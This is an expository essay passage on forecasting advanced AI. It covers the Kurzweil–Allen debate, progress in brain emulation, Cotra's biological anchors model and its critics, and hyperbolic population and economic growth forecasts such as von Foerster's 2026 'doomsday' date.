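Kurzweil (2011) replied about a week later in *Kurzweil Responds*. He complained that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which he had written to answer objections such as that "software is stuck in the mud" and that the brain is too complicated.

The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information. Much of it is repetitive, so Kurzweil estimated that it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, of which about half describes the brain. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so 25 million bytes can't specify them one by one. He concluded that the brain must consist of a few basic designs repeated many times, and that Allen and Greaves were wrong to think every structure has to be worked out separately.

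The size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The code that trains a language model may be only a few thousand lines long, and nobody can work out from those lines how the trained model will translate a poem. Biologists who want to use the genome as a blueprint also need to know how an embryo carries out the genome's instructions. The genome also doesn't contain what a person learns after birth.

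Kurzweil also argued that software improves quickly. He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But programmers already knew how to solve that problem in 1988, whereas they did not know how to write even a slow program with common sense.

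Lincoln Cannon had published a different answer a few days after the essay. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. If that is true of brains, researchers could copy one without getting past the complexity brake.

### What brain emulation has achieved

Research on brain emulation, which tries to reproduce a particular nervous system in software, directly tests both positions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on LessWrong, divides the work into scanning, which maps the cells and their connections, and "functionalization", which turns that map into a model of how they behave.

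The worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 mapped neurons, shows how large the gap between computing power and ability can be. In 2020 Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model yet captured even half of the biological behavior of its nervous system. This supports the point Allen and Greaves made with their bird example. It also counts against Cannon's hope of copying a brain without understanding it, at least when the copy starts from a wiring diagram alone.

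The best survey of later progress is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). In the post announcing it, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, they count two complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, each with about 140,000 neurons. Recording the activity of those neurons is harder. They define a whole-brain recording as one that simultaneously captures at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. By that standard, nobody had recorded the individual spikes of a whole brain in any animal, during any behavior. They thought it plausible that researchers would do this within the next few years for animals with fewer than a million neurons. Hormones and other slow chemical signals are even harder to record, and a wiring diagram doesn't show them.

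Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, had already built a simulation of the fly brain from its wiring diagram. He gave all the neurons the same simple rules for firing and set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. The model made good predictions about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. So a wiring diagram carries a lot of information about function, but predicting a few reflexes is much less than reproducing all of a fly's behavior.

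The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that supercomputers can now simulate entire small nervous systems and simplified brains on the scale of a mammal's. But a simulation of the right size does not necessarily behave correctly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares twelve landmark simulations on ten biological features. It finds that they model connections well, but that researchers have done little to check their behavior against the animal's. It identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

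The cost of mapping the brain's wiring partly supports Kurzweil. It was about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, has fallen since, and on the same projection will approach $1 by 2030. That would mean the cost halves every 3.1 years on average. The table multiplies the two prices by the neuron counts in the accompanying *Research Report*, though the real cost per neuron differs between species.

| Animal | Neurons | Cost at $16,000 per neuron | Cost at $1 per neuron |
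|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 300 | $4.8 million | $300 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | $1.6 billion | $100,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $2.2 billion | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $1.1 trillion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $1.4 quadrillion | $86 billion |

Brain scanning has improved exponentially, as Kurzweil said it would, but much more slowly than his usual rule of one doubling a year. His forecast of effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s was far too early. Even the model of a fly's brain is crude, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

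It isn't clear whether the complexity brake is the reason. Allen and Greaves expected theories of the brain to become ever more complicated, while people who build emulations mostly say they lack measurements. Settling the question will require better recordings, which might show that simple models are good enough or, as Allen and Greaves would predict, reveal more complexity.

### How training bypassed the dispute

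The AI systems of 2026 were based on a loose idea from neuroscience, a network of simple units with adjustable connections. Their designers developed most of the systems' abilities by training these networks, without using brain scans.

Training a language model starts with a network whose parameters are random numbers. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have improved the prediction. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in the right direction, then repeats the process with more text. After trillions of tokens, the network can answer questions, translate and write programs, although no engineer wrote rules for grammar, geography or Python. Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning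 computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write.

Allen and Greaves assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Training removes that requirement, and later systems are much less brittle than the programs they had in mind, since one language model can discuss chess, diagnose a fault in a program and draft a contract. Their claim that intelligence is hard to understand has held up better. Researchers can read every parameter in a trained network and repeat any experiment on it, yet they still find it hard to explain how it works. So the complexity brake may well be real, but it slows progress in explaining these systems more than progress in what they can do.

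Kurzweil was closer on the timing than on the method. Software improved after hardware got faster, much as he expected, but reverse engineering the brain, which he relied on, contributed little. If a forecast for 2029 or 2045 turns out to be right, it will probably not be because anyone figured out how the brain produces intelligence.

Training also changes which hardware a forecaster should count. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times more.

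### A model at the low end of the brain range

Mistral Large 4, an October 2026 model from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, the running compute is

2 × 49 × 10^9 ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

10^11 FLOP per token × 100 tokens per second = 10^13 FLOP/s.

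This figure is at the bottom of Carlsmith's main range for the brain and a hundredth of his central figure. It leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. It also depends on how fast the operator chooses to run the model. Running it ten times more slowly cuts its FLOP/s tenfold without making it any less able. A brain's speed can't be adjusted this way, so the comparison is loose.

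The same example shows that arithmetic speed alone doesn't determine how fast a model runs. The calculation needs only about 1% of an Nvidia H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed, but the chip has to read all 49 billion active parameters for every token. At one byte each and 100 tokens a second, that is 4.9 trillion bytes a second. An H100's memory delivers about 3.4 trillion, so one chip would be too slow to serve a single user at that rate. Operators get around this by using several chips, or by answering many users at once so that each reading of a parameter serves more than one conversation.

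A language model at this speed can write a 500-word page in about seven seconds, and a good one can do it in dozens of languages, which no person can do. But the same model can't learn a job over several months as a new employee does, and it may make mistakes on an unfamiliar problem that a careful teenager would avoid.

Strengths like these show that some tasks that brains perform can be done with less computing power than a brain has. A pocket calculator uses a tiny fraction of the brain's operations, yet it multiplies better than any human. People are slow at long multiplication because they didn't evolve to do it, and the same may be true of remembering the contents of a million books.

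The weaknesses are harder to interpret. If the brain needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, the model already has as much computing power as a person, and its weaknesses must come from its software, memory or training. If the brain needs 10^15, the model might be weak partly because it is too small. An hour of the model's output at 100 tokens a second takes about 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 35 seconds.

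One way to tell whether a model's weakness comes from too little computing power or from poor software is to see what removes it. If a larger model trained in the same way no longer makes the mistake, size was probably the problem. If a newer model of the same size no longer makes it, the older one had enough computing power but poor software. Both happen. Better algorithms have steadily reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance, which suggests that poor software was a large part of the problem, but doesn't show that it is the only remaining obstacle.

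### How much data learning takes

People learn from far less text than models do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 130 million words by age 18. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 85,000 times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, also practiced far more than a person could. It played 4.9 million games against itself during training, according to Carlsmith, while a professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

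A child learns from more than words. On the rough assumption that each of the million fibers in an optic nerve carries ten bits a second, two eyes deliver about 10^15 bytes during the waking hours of the first 18 years. Llama's 15 trillion tokens come to about 6 × 10^13 bytes, so by this count the child gets sixteen times as much data. But much of what the eyes deliver is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so vision can't explain most of the gap.

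Evolution may explain some of the difference in ability, because babies are born with a brain that already suits the world they will live in. But Kurzweil argues that the genome holds only 25 million bytes of information about the brain, less than a thousandth of the space that 49 billion one-byte parameters take up. That limits how much knowledge babies can inherit, so the genome would have to supply mainly a good way of learning rather than a store of facts.

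A network's size could also affect how much data it needs. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter. A person has at least 10^14 synapses and takes in roughly one word for every million of them. Larger networks generally need fewer examples to reach a given performance, so a much larger network might learn more like a person. Nobody has trained a network with 10^14 parameters on only as many words as a child takes in, and with current methods it would probably just memorize them.

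How much inefficient learning matters depends on the task. A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as the hardware allows, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. For programming or general knowledge, examples are plentiful, so inefficient learning raises the cost of training but doesn't prevent it. In mathematics and Go, a program can check the answers, so a system can produce its own practice material. But a new employee at a small company may have to learn how it works from a few dozen conversations, and a scientist may be able to run only a handful of experiments. Models can learn some things from a few examples in a conversation, but people are still better at building on such experience for years.

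The brain proves that learning from this little data is possible, but nobody knows how to reproduce it. If someone works out how, forecasts based on the data and computing power today's methods need could give dates that are much too late.

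## Forecasts from the cost of training a human-level system

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train something like a brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer could run one. She wrote the draft at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Carlsmith had estimated the brain's computation, and used his estimate as one of her inputs. A biological anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the computation a brain does while a child grows up, that serves as a first guess at the compute needed for training.

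Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra associates it with a rise in economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defines it more concretely as systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such systems might still be unable to do some things that a capable person can, so transformative AI could arrive somewhat before human-level AI.

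### From running compute to training compute

Most of Cotra's estimates come from one formula:

training compute = F × H × N.

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second. H is the length of a training example in subjective seconds, and N is the number of examples.

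Cotra sets F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than evolved ones. She infers from the proportions of existing neural networks that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The number of training examples needed, N, grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many examples.

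Her biggest source of uncertainty was H, which she calls the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. (METR's time horizon, which measures finished models, is a different quantity.) A model learning to answer customer-service calls gets useful feedback within minutes at most, and usually within a few words, since much of the work is learning to write sensible English. A model learning to master a new trade over several months might need all of those months before anyone could tell how well it had learned.

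Suppose training takes 10^14 examples, which is about what Cotra's median estimates imply. The cost then depends on how long each example lasts:

- one second: 10^16 × 1 × 10^14 = 10^30 FLOP
- one day: 10^16 × 86,400 × 10^14 ≈ 9 × 10^34 FLOP
- one year: 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^37 FLOP

Real training would mix short and long examples, and their average length depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's calculations, a developer uses a fixed share of the data for skills that take a second, the same share of the remainder for the next longest skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average example lasts 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

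### The anchors and their weights

Cotra did not know which comparison with biology was right, so she gave each one a probability. The medians below assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
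| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples lasting up to 32 years, typically about one year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

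The long-horizon network was her cautious default. She thought there was an 80% chance that this much computation or less would be enough, even with the methods of 2020. She gave the medium horizon more weight because developers might break long tasks into shorter ones, or train systems on short tasks and find that the skills carry over to long ones.

The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched through compact genomes of about 750 million bytes instead of adjusting every synapse. Cotra doubted that engineers could soon design anything as compact. She supposed that a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain might be enough to learn new video games as people do. If engineers could match the genome's compactness, she calculated, training such a model would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, but nobody had produced a model with that ability.

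The economist David Roodman's main criticism, in a review quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of this "ecumenical" approach. Averaging rival hypotheses keeps the full spread between them, here thirteen orders of magnitude. A Bayesian alternative would treat each anchor as a noisy measurement of the same quantity and give the most precise ones the most weight. This would narrow the estimate, but it only makes sense if the anchors do measure the same quantity.

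### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check, because developers have already spent that much. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, the total is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, a StarCraft program (2019) | 10^23 | 0.1 |
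| PaLM, Google (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 4, xAI (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

None of these models can do everything a capable person can, so a human lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods developers have used so far. An error in the brain estimate probably can't explain this. Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives lifetime totals of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's training exceeded even the highest. If the brain performed 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP, more than anyone has used to train a model, but Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

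Cotra expected a machine to need more than one human lifetime of learning. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar had practiced for ten thousand lifetimes. She also allowed for the head start that evolution gives babies. Christiano had found that manufacturing a technology tended to be 1,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than growing its natural counterpart. Cotra therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily", to get 10^27.

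She then lowered the probability she gave to requirements below 10^27, and ruled out anything below the 10^23 used to train AlphaStar. Training AlphaStar cost only about $1 million, so if slightly more computation could transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it. This adjustment moved the median to 10^28.

Grok 4 used a twentieth of that, but with better algorithms than those of 2020. If the compute needed for a given performance fell threefold a year for five years, it fell by a factor of 3^5 = 243, and Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. By that measure, developers have passed even the adjusted anchor by a factor of twelve. This is fairly strong evidence against the anchor, but not proof, because Cotra's distribution has a long tail of higher values, and algorithms that reduce the compute language models need may not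 help equally with whatever those models still lack.

### Repeating evolution

To estimate evolution's computation, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was a tiny animal with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Neurons are about 600 million years old, or roughly 10^16 seconds. The total is

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

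That is 2 × 10^14 times as much as Grok 4 used. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, closing the gap would take

log(2 × 10^14) ÷ log(5) ≈ 20.5 years,

which from Grok 4's release in July 2025 leads to about the start of 2046.

Developers would run out of money long before then. At late-2025 prices, AI chips running at full speed for five years perform about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per dollar, so 10^41 operations would cost $7 × 10^21. Even if price-performance improved 1.5-fold every year until 2046, they would still cost about 14,000 times today's annual world output. Anyone who thinks human-level AI needs as much computation as evolution did should expect it only after enormous improvements in algorithms, if at all.

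There are good reasons to think that training a human-level system would take far less computation than evolution used. On Cotra's accounting, all of AlphaStar's training equals less than one second of evolution. If training needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Evolution also wasted computation, because population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed rather than how many a search needs, and luck often decides which animals survive. Cotra didn't lower the evolution anchor for this, partly because she had left out the evolution that came before neurons.

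### When training becomes affordable

The other half of Cotra's model estimates when a developer could pay for each amount of computation. Epoch AI's guide to the draft gives her three trends:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- After 2025, the most that a developer will spend on one training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.
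- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

If better algorithms halve the required compute every 2.5 years, these trends together multiply effective compute (training compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) by 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5), or about 2.5, each year.

Combining the requirement with these trends gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Of the remaining 22% chance that it would not arrive by 2100, 10 percentage points came from her assumption that it would not arrive this century if the requirement exceeded the evolution anchor. She thought the model overstated the chance of an early date, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance of a late one, because researchers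 would have decades to find other methods.

In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. The main reason was that she now required less of the model. She had pictured one that could do almost all remote work, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most AI research might be enough, because much better AI would soon follow. Such a model might not need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, which made it more plausible that short training examples would suffice. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which made the earlier forecast about two and a half years too late, assuming 2.5-fold annual growth.

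### Do biological quantities constrain engineers?

Yudkowsky rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that measurements of living things are of very little use in predicting when engineers will build a machine that does the same job, because the machine will use its resources differently. For instance, nobody could have used the energy an albatross spends crossing an ocean to predict when an airliner would cross one. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find fundamentally new methods, whose effect nobody could express as a steady gain in efficiency. If current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, he thought, somebody would probably find better ones first.

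He therefore expected AI earlier than Cotra did, but he gave few numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions one, a half-serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030.

Karnofsky accepted most of the weaknesses that critics had pointed out, but defended the method in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that training one enormous model is a crude way to build transformative AI, but if it would work and somebody can afford it by a certain year, transformative AI should arrive by about that year. A cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Epoch AI similarly calls the result a "soft upper bound".

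This is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky, since an upper bound doesn't require engineers to copy biology. But an upper bound of 2052 is compatible with arrival in 2027, so it doesn't show that there is plenty of time. Cotra's draft also gave probabilities for early dates, which an upper bound alone can't provide. The bound may also be wrong, because the crude method may not work at any price that developers can pay.

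A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist criticized a different part of the model, which he said mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, developers will eventually be able to afford the amount required by any anchor, even evolution. His other criticism, which turned out to be more important, was that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image recognition and admitted spending less time on this input than on any other.

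### Which inputs were wrong

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in 2023. In his version, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work before it can do all of it. Partly automated research then speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, so the next stage of automation comes sooner. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a retrospective by the essayist Scott Alexander, this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

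Alexander compares the inputs of both models with data from 2020 to 2025, relying on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing. They ignored the growing length of training runs, which made their forecasts somewhat too slow. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year. The measured rate was about 200%, a threefold gain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also gives a threefold yearly fall in the cost of developing a model of a given quality.

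By Alexander's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is growth of about 140,000-fold instead of about 600-fold. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the gap arose because the forecast underestimated algorithmic progress. *Takeoff speeds update*, which also uses Epoch AI's data, gives a wider gap, with growth of about 12-fold a year instead of the original model's 2.5-fold.

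Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on research by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers can improve faster on one well-defined test than on a broad goal. That adjustment made her estimate less accurate, but even without it she would have had efficiency growing about 1.7-fold a year, well short of threefold. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left to find, while frontier models still had a lot of room for improvement.

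In the retrospective, Alexander also revisits the length of training examples. Since models can now complete tasks that take people hours, he concludes that the short-horizon anchor, which assumes examples lasting seconds, is ruled out and that something like the medium horizon is most plausible. This seems to confuse the length of the training examples with the length of the tasks a trained model can do. Developers trained these models largely to predict the next token, which is about the shortest kind of example there is, and the models still learned to do much longer tasks. This supports Cotra's suggestion that training on short examples can teach skills needed for long tasks, so if anything it makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

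The disagreement matters less than it would have in 2020, because fast growth shortens the time between reaching one anchor and the next. The table starts from Grok 4's 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, in 2020's terms, and shows when the largest training run would reach each median.

| Anchor | Growth of 3.6-fold a year | Growth of 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10^31 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Genome, 3 × 10^33 | 2033 | 2029 |
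| Medium horizon, 3 × 10^34 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Long horizon, 10^38 | 2041 | 2034 |
| Evolution, 10^41 | 2046 | 2037 |

The medium-horizon date of 2030 matches the one Alexander reports from Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with the newer data. But the dates after about 2030 in the right-hand column are probably too early, because spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for much longer.

Correcting the growth rates also does not test the estimate of how much computation training requires. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. He credits Cotra with predicting that progress would come smoothly from more computation, and notes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026. Yudkowsky's broader argument for dates before 2050 looks better, since it required only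 that either existing methods succeed early or someone find new ones.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn reworked Cotra's model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and judged 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for improvements in algorithms and in the price of computing. If she had used a range for algorithmic progress that included a threefold yearly gain, her model would have given dates around 2030 a probability considerably above 8%.

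## Forecasts from accelerating population and economic growth

Some forecasters date the singularity by fitting a curve to centuries of data on population or economic output. They find that growth has sped up as the total has risen, and they extend the curve to the year when it reaches infinity. They do not estimate the brain's computation, the price of hardware or the cost of training. The best-known date from this method, 13 November 2026, passed last month.

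### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Let x be the size of something that grows, such as a population, and suppose that

dx/dt = a × x^(1+b),

where a is a positive constant. The growth rate, dx/dt divided by x, is then a × x^b. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the growth rate rises with size, and the solution is

x = [a × b × (T − t)]^(−1/b),

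which reaches infinity at the finite date T. This is hyperbolic growth. When b is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 40 years, the next three take 20, 10 and 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. Nothing real can become infinite, so T is the date by which the pattern must have broken.

The same equation gives the time left from the current growth rate:

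T − t = 1 ÷ (b × growth rate).

With b at 1, a quantity growing 2% a year is 50 years from infinity, one growing 10% is 10 years away, and one growing 30% is a little over three years away. A predicted date for infinity therefore implies growth rates for the years before it, which other people can check decades in advance.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to the human population in *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*. Population researchers usually assumed that growth slows as a population fills its environment, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his students suspected that people were different because they communicate and form coalitions. A larger population might then be better at protecting its members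 from nature, so its growth rate would rise.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a b of about 1.01. For 1993, the bracket is 33.87 and the formula gives about 5.5 billion people. For 2020, the bracket is only 6.87 and the formula gives about 27 billion.

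| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.9 billion | 3.2 billion | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion | 2.9% | about 1.5% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | about 1% |

The choice of day was partly a joke. The decimal 0.87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The three researchers were more serious about the curve, and calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and they themselves, in 1960, to within about ten.

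In an October 2026 *Science* essay quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found that the formula consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Population began to fall below the formula's curve only around 1993.

By then the mechanism had been failing for thirty years. The formula requires growth to keep speeding up, but according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, population growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963 and then declined. Cohen told Popular Science (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". In 1963 the population was above the curve and growing faster than it, so it took decades to fall behind.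 In 1990 the totals alone still suggested that the forecast was on course.

The growth rate fell because people chose to have fewer children. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for this. That is slightly unfair, because the forecast explicitly depended on past growth continuing, and the paper recommended halving the birth rate. Von Foerster and his students thought halving it would be extraordinarily difficult and would require a deliberate system of control. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as the historian Alan MacEachern points out in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and most countries made this reduction without such a system.

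On the predicted day, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and many governments were worried about too few births. The margin of error does not explain the gap. Even if we move the date of infinite population to the late end of the margin, in 2032, and keep the other constants the same, the formula gives 33 billion people for November 2026.

The curve also fits the distant past less well than its reputation suggests. It gives a first-century population of about 95 million, roughly a third to a half of most modern estimates, and dates the first human to 200 billion years ago. Growth had also departed from its trend before. Birchenall notes that someone extrapolating from Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

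### From population to technology

A curve that fits population says nothing about machines unless population and technology are connected. Michael Kremer, who later shared a Nobel prize in economics, proposed a connection in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, and that an idea can benefit everybody once someone has had it. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed that for most of history better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, so population kept pace with technology. Together these give

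dN/dt = c × N^2,

which is the hyperbolic equation with b equal to 1.

Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by about 1500, when regular contact resumed. Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had advanced furthest, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland, had died out. The test has only five cases, and the regions also differed in their climates, crops and animals. Kremer did not forecast a singularity. In his full model, population growth slows because people who become rich enough have fewer children.

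Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had already worked out what would happen if machines took the place of the extra people. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), he supposed that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the research community, and that a fixed yearly budget buys artificial researchers who join it. In simplified form, if C is the size of the community, P the computing power that a dollar buys, and k and R constants, then

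dP/dt = k × C × P and dC/dt = R × P.

Combining the two gives dC/dt = (k/2) × C^2 plus a constant, so the community grows hyperbolically even though the budget does not increase. Solomonoff called the date when the community becomes infinite the "infinity point". The process can start only once machines can do researchers' work, so the equations give the time from that event to the infinity point, but not the date of the event itself.

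In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson found that three periods of steady exponential growth could describe two million years of world output, as could a smooth hyperbola. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth became between 140 and 250 times faster at each transition. If another such jump followed, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. The evidence is weak because the pattern consists of only two jumps. Unlike the hyperbola, his model does not reach infinite output at a finite date, and it includes no gradual acceleration that would warn people before a jump.

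The dates closest to the present come from lists of milestones. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who models long-run history, analyzed two lists of turning points, such as the origin of life and the invention of writing. Kurzweil had used one list, and the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled the other. Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits each list almost perfectly, reaching infinity in 2029 for Kurzweil's and 2027 for Panov's. He noticed that both dates were close to von Foerster's, but he did not expect runaway progress. He thought they more likely mark an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows.

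The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because people know more about the recent past and consider more of it important. In almost any list of milestones, the gaps therefore shrink towards the time when the list was written. Extrapolating from a medieval list of turning points might well have given a date for the singularity in the late Middle Ages.

David Roodman avoided this problem by using estimates of world output. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, adds random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that it yields a range of dates instead of one. He fitted it to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and the fitted model's median date for infinite output was 2047.

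Roodman took the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable over long periods and could explode or collapse. He did not believe output would become infinite, but he considered AI the most plausible cause of an explosion. When he added natural resources to the model, collapse became one of the possible outcomes. He also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

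By the formula for the time left, if output is to become infinite in 2047, the world economy should already be growing by almost 5% a year if b is 1, or more than 9% if b is one half. Actual growth is about 3%. Starting from that rate, the formula gives a date of about 2060 if b is 1 and 2093 if b is one half. Even these dates assume that growth will begin to accelerate again. Growth was closer to 5% in the 1960s and has fallen since, although the world economy has become several times larger.

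### S-curves and an economy that has not sped up

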